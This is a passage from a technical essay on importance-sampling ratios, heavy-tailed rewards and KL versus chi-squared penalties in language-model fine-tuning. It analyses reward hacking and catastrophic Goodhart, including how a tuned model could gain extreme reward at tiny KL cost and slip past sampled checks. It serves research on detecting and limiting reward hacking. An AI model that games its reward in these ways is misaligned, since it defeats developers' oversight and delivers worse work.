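| 1.43 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 1.1 | infinite |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.4 | infinite |
| 1.11 | 0.9 | 10 | 6.7 | infinite |
| 1 or less | no optimum | | | |

The variance of w is already infinite at a KL divergence of 0.31 nats, which most people would consider small. Lowering β from 2 to 1.25 raises the minimum sample size for a useful weighted estimate from 100 texts to 100,000. The reward is the same in every row and may be perfectly accurate. Its exponential tail isn't heavy even in the broad sense, so an accurate, light-tailed reward can give w a heavy tail if β is small enough.

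The last row has no optimum because Z is infinite. In this family of tuned models, each extra unit of average reward eventually adds about λ nats of KL divergence, which increases the penalty by about λβ. If λβ is below 1, the extra reward always exceeds the added penalty, and the objective rises without limit. At λβ = 1 the two nearly cancel, but a logarithmic term remains, so the objective still has no maximum.

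For a power-law reward, Z is infinite at every β, so no penalty is strong enough to produce an optimum. The same holds for any reward that is heavy-tailed in the broad sense, including one whose tail falls like exp(−√x) and whose moments are all finite. Kwa and colleagues prove that for such rewards a model can gain unlimited reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model. A real language model has finitely many texts, so an optimum exists, but it may put nearly all of its probability on the few texts with the highest scores.

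The map from reward to ratio also depends on the penalty. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) limit the Rényi divergence of some order α above 1 instead of the KL divergence. The best model under this limit has w proportional to (r − c)^(1/(α−1)) for rewards above a threshold c, and zero below it. At α = 2, which amounts to limiting the chi-squared divergence, w grows linearly with the reward above c. An exponentially distributed reward then gives w an exponential tail (k = 0), and a power-law reward with finite variance gives w the same tail shape as the reward. The power law in the table therefore comes from the KL penalty as much as from the reward.

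### How close training comes to the optimum

These results describe an ideal that real training doesn't reach. Dandapanthula and colleagues say they assume, for simplicity, that training produces the exponential formula. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that sampling exactly from π* is impractical because choosing each token would require a sum over every possible continuation of the text.

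Training also relies on answers that the model samples, so a run that samples a million answers will almost certainly miss a kind of answer that the base model writes once in a billion, unless training on related answers first makes it more likely. In the far tail, w may therefore be much smaller than the formula predicts. Training can also change things that the reward doesn't measure, such as tone or length, and so produce large ratios that the formula doesn't predict.

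An analyst can approximate the ideal without training anything. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts from a base model, scored them, and weighted each in proportion to exp(r/β). Multiplying a weight by 8,192 gives an estimate of w. This works only for moderate tuning, because the estimate can't exceed 8,192 and the KL divergence on such a pool can't exceed 9.0 nats. For a fine-tuned model, the analyst can plot log w against r for many answers to one prompt. At the optimum, the points lie on a straight line with slope 1/β, and scatter around that line shows how much of the change in probability the reward doesn't explain.

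### Best-of-n depends only on ranks

The exponential formula is sensitive to the scale of the reward. Zhang and colleagues made rewards heavier-tailed for an experiment by raising the size of each score to a power and keeping its sign, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. If the original scores are standard normal, w is log-normal. Squaring them in this way gives an exponential tail with λ = 1/2, so k = 2/β and an optimum exists only for β above 2. If they are cubed, no optimum exists for any β.

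Best-of-n is a way of using a reward that ignores the scale. It draws n answers from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. Write u for the share of base answers that score below a given answer, and assume there are no ties. All n draws fall below that level with probability uⁿ, and differentiating gives

w = n · u^(n−1).

With n = 100, the ratio is 100 for the best possible answer, 37 at the 99th percentile and 0.6 at the 95th. It never exceeds n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact formula for a finite set of answers that implies the same limit. It also shows that the usual expression for the KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper bound. If the base model has just two equally likely answers, the better one's ratio never reaches 2 and the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, however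 large n is.

Mroueh gives the corresponding bound on the chi-squared divergence, (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is 49 for n = 100. The next table compares best-of-100 with two KL-penalised optima that have the same KL divergence of 3.6 nats:

| Tuning | True k | Chi-squared divergence | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100, any reward without ties | −1 | 49 | 100 |
| KL optimum, Gaussian reward | 0 | 1,380 | no limit |
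| KL optimum, exponential reward | 0.85 | infinite | no limit |

The k of −1 means that ratios just below the limit are spread almost evenly. The estimate from a sample, k-hat, may not be close to −1. With 10,000 base texts, it would be strongly negative for n = 10, slightly negative for n = 100, and far above 1 for n = 1,000. When n = 1,000, selection concentrates on about the top 0.1% of answers, but the fit uses the top 3%, so it mixes ratios near 1,000 with ratios near zero. Because k-hat depends only on n and the sample size, it would be the same whether the reward is Gaussian or power-law, and however accurate the reward is.

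*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method between best-of-n and the exponential formula. Like best-of-n, it draws n answers, but it picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the scaled reward. Its ratio can't exceed n either, since no answer can be picked with probability above 1. As n grows at a fixed scale, the distribution of the picked answer approaches π*, so a heavy tail can emerge only as the upper limit on the ratio rises.

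Best-of-n can hack a reward even when the reward has Gaussian tails, and even though the ratio w never exceeds n. Suppose half of the base model's answers are correct, with scores that are normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the incorrect answers' scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Among answers that score above 1, 62% are correct, so mild selection helps. Above 4, only 6% are correct. The best of 200 answers scores above 4 about 91% of the time, so best-of-200 returns a wrong answer in more than 85% of cases, compared with 50% for the base model.

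The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds that real reward models give correct answers higher scores on average, but that the scores of incorrect answers often vary more. This unequal spread causes the problem. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that if every answer's score has Gaussian error of the same size, the true quality of the selected answer approaches its maximum as n grows.

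### A harmless phrase with an enormous ratio

An example in the other direction is a model tuned to begin every answer with the same polite sentence and otherwise write exactly as before. If the base model began one in a billion answers with that sentence, w is a billion for every text the tuned model writes, and the KL divergence is 20.7 nats.

If the ratio were exactly a billion for every prompt, it would not affect k-hat on the tuned model's texts, since k-hat does not depend on constant factors. More realistically, the base probability of the greeting would vary with the prompt, since a greeting is a more natural reply to "hello" than to a request for code. If the logarithm of that probability is roughly normal across prompts, with a standard deviation of 3, then 10,000 tuned texts would give a k-hat of about 1. The tail would then be as heavy as in a serious case of reward hacking, even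 though tuning changed only the greeting.

A heavy tail in w is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reward hacking. To find out which high-ratio texts are exploits, someone has to read them or score them with a better measure of quality than the training reward.

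## The argument that heavy-tailed reward error defeats a KL penalty

Developers add a KL penalty to keep a model close to its base, hoping this will limit how much it can exploit errors in the reward. The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this penalty as the most popular form of regularisation, used in most implementations as of 2026. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail completely when the errors are heavy-tailed.

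They split the measured reward U into the true utility V, which is what the developer wants, and an error X, so that U = V + X. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They use "catastrophic Goodhart" for tuned models that earn an arbitrarily high U while their average V is no better than the base model's. The training is then useless, though not necessarily harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the useless case the weak form of the law and the harmful case the strong form, and prove that the tail of the error determines which form occurs.

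### Four theorems

| Theorem | Assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A heavy-tailed distribution of rewards with a finite mean | Some other distribution has a mean as high as you like and a KL divergence from the first as small as you like |
| 2 | A light-tailed distribution | A limit on the KL divergence limits the mean, and the gain goes to zero as the KL divergence does |
| 3 | A model that writes texts, with a reward that depends only on the finished text and is heavy-tailed, with a finite mean, under the base model | Some tuned model does what Theorem 1 describes |
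| 4 | V and X light-tailed and independent, V without an upper limit, U continuous | As β goes to zero, the average V of the best KL-penalised model grows without limit |

"Heavy-tailed" has the broad meaning here (a tail that falls more slowly than any exponential), and "light-tailed" means everything else.

Catastrophic Goodhart follows from applying Theorem 3 to U and Theorem 2 to V. If V is light-tailed but the error makes U heavy-tailed, there are tuned models whose average U goes to infinity while their KL divergence goes to zero, and any gain in their average V goes to zero too. This argument doesn't require the error to be independent of the utility; only the positive result in Theorem 4 does.

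The best KL-penalised model multiplies each base probability by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). If V and X are independent under the base model, the second factor changes only the distribution of X, so V is distributed exactly as if the developer had trained on V alone. This argument requires the average of exp(U/β) to be finite at every β, which is a stricter condition than light tails. For example, an exponential reward is light-tailed but has no optimum when β is too small.

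### The construction, with numbers

Suppose that rewards over the base model's texts start at 1 and exceed x with probability x^(−3). Their mean is 1.5. The base model then writes a text with a reward above 1,000 with probability 10^(−9). Let the tuned model write such texts with probability 0.001, and leave the relative probabilities within each group as they were. The ratio w is a million for texts above the threshold and 0.999 for all others, so

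KL divergence = 0.001 · log(1,000,000) + 0.999 · log(0.999) ≈ 0.013 nats.

Rewards above 1,000 average 1,500, so the mean reward rises by about 0.001 × 1,500 = 1.5, which doubles it. The chi-squared divergence is about 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000.

A higher threshold makes the same gain even cheaper. To raise the mean by roughly c, the tuned model needs to put a probability of about c/t on rewards above t, and this costs about

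(c/t) · log(1 / P₀(r > t))

nats. For a power law the logarithm grows like log t, and for a tail like exp(−√x) it grows like √t. Divided by t, both go to zero. For an exponential reward with rate λ the logarithm is λt, so the cost stays near cλ however high the threshold. This is why the boundary falls exactly where the broad definition of a heavy tail puts it.

The gain can also grow with t. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this by giving the extreme rewards a probability of t^(−0.8) instead of 1/t. With the cubic tail above and t at one million, this raises the mean reward by about 24 with a KL divergence of 0.0005 nats.

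Such a model would be hard to detect. It behaves like its base in 999 answers out of 1,000, and a sample of 1,000 of its answers has a 37% chance of containing none of the extreme ones. Texts sampled from the base model don't help, because the average of w over them would be 0.999, close enough to 1 to pass the check that exposes larger missed regions.

But the theorems prove only that such models exist, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training might never produce one. They think it more likely that, under an ordinary penalty, the reward and the KL divergence would both grow large, and perhaps V too. They worry more about training that caps the KL divergence or adjusts β to hold it at a target. In their toy model, a system can change the quality of its answers, how often it hacks and how severely. Once the average reward is large, a system that makes its hacks more severe within the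 same KL budget loses less by lowering the quality of its answers than by hacking less often.

A bounded reward would rule out the construction, but it has a drawback where the true stakes are heavy-tailed. With clipped rewards, for example, a trading agent has no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

### When the chi-squared divergence catches it

The change in the mean reward is the average, over base texts, of (w − 1)(r − m), where m is the base mean. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product can't exceed the square root of the product of the average squares. Therefore

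rise in mean reward ≤ (standard deviation of r) × √(chi-squared divergence).

If the reward has finite variance, a small chi-squared divergence guarantees a small change in reward, which a small KL divergence doesn't.

For a tail like t^(−a), moving probability c/t above t gives a chi-squared divergence of about (c/t)² / t^(−a) = c² · t^(a−2). This grows with t when a is above 2, which is exactly when the reward's variance is finite. It stays level at a = 2 and shrinks to zero when a is between 1 and 2. With a = 1.5, c = 1 and t = 1,000, the mean reward rises by 2.9 while the chi-squared divergence is only 0.03.

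Higher orders of Rényi divergence can constrain heavier tails. The same calculation for order α gives a quantity that grows when a is above α/(α − 1), which is 2 at order 2 and 1.5 at order 3. Zhang and colleagues prove that at any fixed Rényi budget of order above 1, the reward stays bounded for tails that fall like exp(−x^θ), including heavy tails, where θ is below 1. They also trained models on artificially heavy-tailed rewards and on rewards attacked with adversarial token sequences. In both settings, higher orders limited extreme rewards better than KL did and kept the training reward in closer agreement with a trusted one.

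The Cauchy–Schwarz bound is exact when w − 1 is proportional to r − m. With the cubic tail, w = 2r − 2 has this form and also raises the mean reward by 1.5. It does so by making every answer likelier in proportion to how far its reward exceeds 1:

| Way of raising the mean reward by 1.5 | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Move 0.1% of answers above 1,000 | 0.013 | 1,000 |
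| Set w = 2r − 2 for every answer | 0.69 | 3 |

The KL penalty is about 50 times smaller for the first method than for the second, but the chi-squared penalty is about 330 times larger. Someone monitoring only the average log-ratio during training would therefore worry about the second method's model instead of the first's.

### Penalising chi-squared instead

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn the Cauchy–Schwarz bound into a guarantee about the true reward. They assume that the measured and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ over the base model's behaviour. Express both in standard deviations, and the measured reward is ρ times the true reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − ρ². Tuning can raise the average remainder by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, and any further gain must come from the true reward:

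gain in true reward ≥ (gain in measured reward − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ.

Both methods in the table raise the measured reward by 1.73 standard deviations. If ρ = 0.9, the second method must raise the true reward by at least 1.09 standard deviations, but for the first method the subtracted term is nearly 14, so the bound allows the true reward to fall a long way.

This is a good reason to care about the tail of w, because the guarantee is vacuous once the tail shape k over base texts reaches 0.5, whatever the KL divergence. A finite but huge chi-squared divergence makes it nearly vacuous. The guarantee also requires both rewards to have finite variance, since otherwise their correlation isn't defined.

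Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. In the one with a language model, a small reward model supplied the training reward, and a larger, more robust reward model served as the true reward. The base model's true reward was 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and training with a chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94 (medians of five runs, at the best strength for each penalty). So nearly all of the benefit came from using either penalty rather than none. The difference of 0.13 between the penalties is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27), although the chi-squared runs varied less. In a simulation of pandemic control, a form of KL penalty gave the best result.

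Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO treats log w as a stand-in for the reward. Their version replaces log w with w + log w, which amounts to penalising both the KL and chi-squared divergences. They keep the KL term because a chi-squared penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, where their derivation breaks down.

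If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best model under the combined penalty has ratios of at most about 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under KL alone. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000. The judge described earlier wrongly rewards a bad output that the base model writes once in 1,000 answers. Under the KL penalty, the tuned model wrote this output 96% of the time. Under the combined penalty, its ratio w would be about 8.8, and the model would write it 0.9% of the time.

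The same arithmetic applies to a hard problem that the base model solves once in 1,000 attempts. The combined penalty keeps the pass rate at 0.9% when it could have been 96%. A chi-squared penalty is stricter about all rare answers, so its usefulness depends on whether high-scoring rare answers are mostly exploits or mostly solutions.

Huang and colleagues also give a statistical argument for the stricter penalty. With it, the amount of preference data needed to match a given good model depends on the average of w over that model's own texts, which is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. For DPO, it depends on the largest such average over all the models that training could produce. However, *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) gives a counterexample in which the data cover the good answers well, but a single sample of a poor answer can lead many preference methods, including the chi-squared version,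 to a very bad model. Staying close to the initial model therefore doesn't prevent this kind of failure.

### Measured reward tails

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues made a first attempt to test whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. They examined two reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 2 7B chat.

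The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on Llama's text. A Hill plot shows how an estimate of the tail shape changes as it includes more of the largest values. For Starling's scores on Llama's text, the plot never levelled off as it should for a power law. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier and a Hill estimate that hovered around 0.20 over part of its range. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the scores were consistent with light tails. They took this as a strong sign that the errors are light-tailed too, because if the error X and the true utility V were both heavy-tailed, the reward U could be light-tailed only if their extremes cancelled.

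A sample of 16,000 can't show much about answers with a probability of 10^(−9), which the construction relies on. The paper therefore also reports a direct search for high-scoring sequences, using an algorithm that chooses which tokens to swap from the reward model's gradients. The best sequence it found was the one mentioned earlier, with a log-probability of about −1,340. It scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and a model that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base model. The paper gives the gain in average reward as 0.02571, but the factors it lists, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), give 0.019.

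Either figure is tiny for a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. With the same divergence, a model could instead give only the top one in about 630,000 of its ordinary answers, which would score more than 4.6 standard deviations above the mean if scores were normally distributed. The search therefore found no way to reach extreme reward with little KL divergence in this one model, though a better search might.

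More recent evidence points the same way but doesn't go deeper into the tail. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* reports Gaussian upper tails for the top 20% of scores, which is far less extreme than one in a billion.

### Light-tailed errors can mislead too

Kwa and colleagues noticed that their findings do not fit easily with earlier experiments. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that optimising against small reward models eventually lowers true quality. Yet such models appear light-tailed, and under Theorem 4, optimisation should succeed when light-tailed errors are independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of utility.

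They show how little dependence it takes. Let V be standard normal, and let the error be normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of V. But an extreme score almost always comes from the noisy middle, so selecting for ever higher scores never lifts the average V above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It is actually 1, because within the noisy band a higher V makes an extreme score more likely.)

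A KL penalty fails in the same way, even when all the tails are Gaussian. In the best-of-200 example, incorrect answers' scores had a lower mean than correct ones' (0 against 1) but a larger standard deviation (2 against 1). With a KL penalty on the same scores, the optimal model's odds of a correct answer are exp(1/β − 1.5/β²). Accuracy peaks at 54% when β = 3, drops back to 50% at β = 1.5, and is below 2% at β = 0.5.

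How soon the damage appears depends on how uneven the errors are. For best-of-n, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* estimates the n at which the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one as

n* ≈ exp((difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²)).

In the example, n* is below 2. If the incorrect answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 2, n* would be about 270,000, and nobody would notice the problem at ordinary sample sizes.

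When the error depends on the goal, a lighter tail can do more harm than a heavier one. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses a case in which large errors coincide with low values of the goal. Optimising the measure then drives the goal to zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail.

For errors that are independent of quality, *Whether or Where?* sorts the outcomes of best-of-n into three regimes. Suppose half of all answers are correct, a correct answer adds 1 to the score, and the rest of the score is error. The share of correct answers among those with a given score is then:

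| Error distribution | Score near 3 | Score near 10 | Score near 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace (two-sided exponential), scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Power law with a = 3 | 84% | 60% | 51% |

An answer that scores s is either correct with an error of s − 1 or incorrect with an error of s. As s grows, the larger error becomes less and less likely relative to the smaller one under a Gaussian, while their relative likelihood stays fixed under a Laplace distribution. Under a power law, the two errors become equally likely, so the score no longer helps distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Consistent with this, Kwa and colleagues also prove that conditioning on a very high reward returns V to its ordinary average when the error is independent and heavy-tailed enough, so the failure is not specific to the KL penalty.

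The paper also generalises the problem caused by Gaussian errors with unequal variances. If one level of true quality has the largest error variance, best-of-n converges to that level as n grows, even if it is the worst one. In simulations where the worst answers had the noisiest scores, the scores ranked pairs of answers correctly as much as 83% of the time in one of the settings where best-of-n failed.

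### How often selection fails in practice

*Whether or Where?* tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score were correct at least as often as answers overall. All six exceptions were in code generation, on the Python problem set MBPP+. One reward model improved accuracy at n = 2 but then reduced it, with a loss of 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. Three others reduced accuracy from the start, and one of them, Starling-7B, lost 16.5 points. Starling-7B belongs to the same family as the model whose scores had looked light-tailed in 2024.

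Failures may be more common with weaker reward models or with more answers, since a pool of 32 can't show a decline that begins at 100. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) tested best-of-n with n up to 1,024 on school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and competition problems, using reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. It reports that as n grew, accuracy typically peaked and then fell while the measured reward kept rising.

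Hsu and colleagues propose adjusting the penalty for each prompt. Their bound on the loss from a faulty reward, which again uses Cauchy–Schwarz, contains √(1 + χ²) times the reward's typical error. Their method estimates a tail index from the highest scores for each prompt and moves from a KL penalty towards a chi-squared penalty as the index rises. In their experiments, the method avoided the late decline of best-of-n and reached higher accuracy than a fixed chi-squared penalty, which stopped improving early.

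They use "heavy tail" in a different sense from Kwa and colleagues' theorems, however. They first scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, then call the tail heavy when many answers score near the maximum. At an index of 10, 63% of answers score within 0.01 of the maximum, so the average of w over those answers can't exceed 1.6. At an index of 0.1, almost none score that high. A heavy tail in this sense leaves little room for extreme ratios, and the index is not comparable with k.

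The shape of the score distribution may also be a poor predictor of failure. *Whether or Where?* used one half of the data to predict where a lower limit on n would improve accuracy in the other half. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions rated 0.98 when based on the correctness of the top-scoring answers and 0.97 when based on ordinary ranking accuracy. They rated 0.36, with an interval that includes chance, when based on the spread of the score tail, the only one of the three measures that needs no correctness labels.

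## Why long texts push the estimate up

A language model's answer may run to thousands of tokens, and w is the product of one ratio per token. Changes too small to notice at any single token can therefore spread the values of w over many orders of magnitude. On long texts, k-hat can exceed 1 even if fine-tuning has made no particular kind of text unusually likely.

### The tail shape of a long text's ratio

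Suppose the tokens are independent and each token's log-ratio has standard deviation σ over base texts. (From here on, σ is this per-token standard deviation, not the scale of a generalized Pareto distribution.) The log-ratio of a text with T tokens is then roughly normal, with standard deviation s = σ√T. So w is roughly log-normal, and its true k is zero at any length.

A sample doesn't reach far enough into the tail to show this. We can work out what k-hat would be by dividing the probability that w exceeds x by the density of w at x. For a generalized Pareto distribution, this quotient is linear in x with slope k. For other smooth distributions, the slope changes with x, and its value at x is the local tail shape, which is the k of the generalized Pareto distribution that matches the tail just above x.

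Now place x at z standard deviations above the mean of the log-ratio, so that x = exp(sz − s²/2). For a log-normal, the quotient is s · x · m(z). Here m(z) is the Mills ratio, the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z divided by its density at z. Since m′(z) = z · m(z) − 1, differentiating the quotient with respect to x gives

k(z) = m(z) · (s + z) − 1.

With 10,000 base texts, the k-hat fit uses the top 3%, so z is about 1.88 and m(z) is 0.441. The table takes σ = 0.1, which corresponds to a KL divergence of only 0.005 nats per token:

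| Tokens | s | KL divergence (nats) | Local tail shape at the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 4,000 | 6.3 | 20 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 50 | 4.2 |

These values come from the formula, not from an experiment. The k-hat of an actual sample would be about a tenth lower, because the fit uses the 300 largest ratios and the local shape decreases further out in the tail. It would still be about 1.1 at 1,000 tokens and 3.7 at 10,000, both above 1, the limit for the true k on base texts.

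Adding more texts lowers the estimate very slowly. For 1,000-token texts, the local shape is still 0.94 with a million texts. It drops below 0.7 only near z = 4, where the 3√S rule sets the threshold when S is about nine billion. The fitted k-hat is slightly lower, so it might drop below 0.7 at around one billion texts.

The high k-hat still correctly indicates that the weighted estimate is unreliable. At 1,000 tokens, as in the earlier example with s = 3, a typical sample misses about 30% of the tuned model's probability. But the high k-hat is not evidence of a power law or of a few extreme exploits. Because text length affects k-hat, values from two models are comparable only if the texts have similar lengths.

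Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) report some evidence for the √T growth in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with answers of up to 8,000 tokens. At each of three points in training, the standard deviation of the log-ratio over the first t tokens closely followed √t. Their ratios compare the model with the slightly older version that wrote the answers, so σ was smaller than in the table. Their limits on the log-ratio were −0.025√t and 0.05√t, and about 5–10% of positions fell outside them, which would imply a σ of roughly 0.02 if the log-ratios were normal. But the standard deviation of a sum can grow as √t even if the sum isn't normal.

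### Where the normal approximation fails

In texts sampled from the base model, a token's likelihood ratio averages 1 whatever tokens came before it, but those earlier tokens can predict how far from 1 the ratio is likely to be. If tuning changed how the model writes code more than how it writes prose, the log-ratio of a program varies more than that of a letter of the same length. The log-ratios of programs and letters pooled together then follow a mixture of normals, which has a heavier tail than a single normal with the same variance.

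Mixing lengths has the same effect, and can even produce a power law. Suppose that the lengths of base texts follow an exponential distribution with mean τ, and that log w is normal for any given length. The average of w^a is then

1 / (1 − a(a − 1)σ²τ/2),

which becomes infinite when a(a − 1) reaches 2/(σ²τ). The tail shape is k = 1/a at that point. With σ = 0.1, this gives k = 0.5 for a mean length of 100 tokens, 0.85 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000. In practice the model's length limit cuts the power law off somewhere, but a sample may not reach that far. No token changed much in this example, and no reward was involved.

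A third problem arises when a few tokens contribute most of the log-ratio. In the earlier example, the early-exit hack appeared in one base answer out of 10,000 and had a ratio of 5,000, compared with 0.5 for ordinary answers. If every answer has 1,000 tokens and the rest of the text varies with σ = 0.1, a typical hack has a ratio of about 34, and about 18 of the 10,000 ordinary answers have a higher one. (The average ratio of a hack is still 5,000, but a few very large values account for most of it.) An analyst who sorted the sample by w would therefore typically find the hack in about nineteenth place, although hacks make up half of the tuned model's output.

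### How many texts importance sampling needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that importance sampling needs about exp(KL) samples. With σ = 0.1, texts of 4,000 tokens reach a KL divergence of 20 nats, so the estimate needs about 5 × 10⁸ such texts.

Let s be the typical size of the fluctuations in log w over the tuned model's texts. A sample size of exp(KL + several s) is enough, and exp(KL − several s) is too small. These limits are very far apart for long texts. At 4,000 tokens, s is 6.3, so adding or subtracting one s in the exponent changes the sample size by a factor of more than 500.

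Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, closed the gap with an exact condition. They consider a sequence of increasingly hard problems in which the sample size n may also grow. For the total weight, which should average 1, their result implies that the estimate converges if and only if w/n goes to zero for texts drawn from the tuned model, so n must become much larger than the ratio of nearly every such text.

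This condition makes exp(KL) look optimistic for a log-normal ratio. Half of the tuned model's texts have a ratio above exp(KL), so a sample of that size is still too small. The next table compares it with the n that exceeds 95% of the tuned model's ratios, and with the n that an analyst would choose by looking at the variance, 1 plus the chi-squared divergence:

| Tokens (σ = 0.1) | exp(KL) | n above 95% of the tuned model's ratios | 1 + chi-squared divergence |
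|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 150 | 27,000 | 22,000 |
| 4,000 | 5 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10²¹ | 7 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10⁴³ |

Beh and colleagues' condition is easy to check for language models, because anyone with access to the tuned model can draw a few hundred texts from it and count how many have a likelihood ratio above n. If many do, n texts from the base model are too few.

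The last column shows why a variance calculation can greatly overstate the sample size needed for long texts. Estimating the variance from the sample can cause the opposite error, making too small a sample look sufficient. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example with 100 coin tosses, which resemble a text of 100 tokens with a two-word vocabulary. The samples come from a fair coin, and the target is a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, so exp(KL) is about 3,700, while the variance calculation gives 2.8 million. The standard error estimated from the sample stayed fairly small at every sample size from one to a million, even where the actual error was large. Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove that a check based on this kind of estimate will pass on any problem, however hard, at some sample size below a bound that depends only on the tolerance. The coin example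 is more relevant in practice, because that bound is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1.

They suggest instead checking that the largest weight's expected share of the total is below a threshold such as 0.01. In the coin example, this check correctly flagged the small samples. It would also flag long texts, because with 10,000 texts of 10,000 tokens each and σ = 0.1, the largest ratio is typically about six times the second largest.

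The same collapse occurs in particle filters, which track a changing system by keeping many guesses about its state and reweighting them after each observation. The weights are products over time, much as w is a product over tokens, and after enough steps a few guesses hold most of the weight. The usual remedy is to copy the guesses with large weights and drop the others. Doing the same with half-written texts from the base model would help little, since the tuned model can generate texts directly. For Bayesian models with many parameters, Dhaka and colleagues (2021) used the apparent tail of a finite sample of ratios to compare variational methods. They gave different advice for problems with few dimensions and problems with many.

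### Substitutes for the whole-text ratio in training

Developers of reinforcement learning methods face the same problem. To save time, they often have the model write a large batch of answers, then update the model many times on that batch. By the later updates, the answers come from an older version of the model, called the old policy. The exact correction for this mismatch multiplies the probability ratios between the new and old policies for each token, and over a long answer the product varies too much. Most methods replace it with something more stable.

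Two 1,000-token answers, both with w = 5,000, illustrate what information the substitutes keep and discard. Fine-tuning raised every token's probability by the same small factor in one answer and changed only the tenth token's probability in the other.

| Quantity | Change spread over all tokens | Change in the tenth token only |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-text ratio | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Largest single-token ratio | 1.009 | 5,000 |
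| The same, capped at 1.2 | 1.009 | 1.2 |
| Length-normalised ratio | 1.009 | 1.009 |
| Ratio of the first 500 tokens | 71 | 5,000 |

Even a perfect substitute would measure a different change, because it compares successive policies rather than the tuned model and its base. The ratio to the base model is the product of the ratios from all the updates. If each update makes a hack 10% more likely, then after 90 updates the hack is more than 5,000 times as likely, even though each update's ratio of 1.1 is within the 0.8 to 1.2 range that PPO commonly uses.

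### Single-token ratios

PPO and its variant GRPO, which scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt, use a separate ratio for each token. This ratio measures the change in that token's probability given the text so far, but leaves out how likely the new policy was to write that text. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, point out that this approximation gets worse as answers grow longer and the policies drift apart.

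*Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026) introduces P3O, a method that monitors the effective sample size (ESS) of these token ratios. P3O caps every token's weight at the batch's normalised ESS, and strengthens a penalty for leaving the older policy as the ESS falls. The researchers tested it on a model that generated answers in 8-bit precision but trained in 16-bit, so the two sets of probabilities differed even for fresh answers. By the 30th iteration, GRPO had made Qwen3-8B-Base worse than the untrained model on all five benchmarks, while P3O kept it above that level.

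The token-level ESS doesn't fall merely because texts are long, so it can be high even when importance sampling over whole texts is hopeless. With σ = 0.1, the token-level ESS is 99% of the number of tokens, but for whole texts of 1,000 tokens, the true ESS is about 0.005% of the number of texts.

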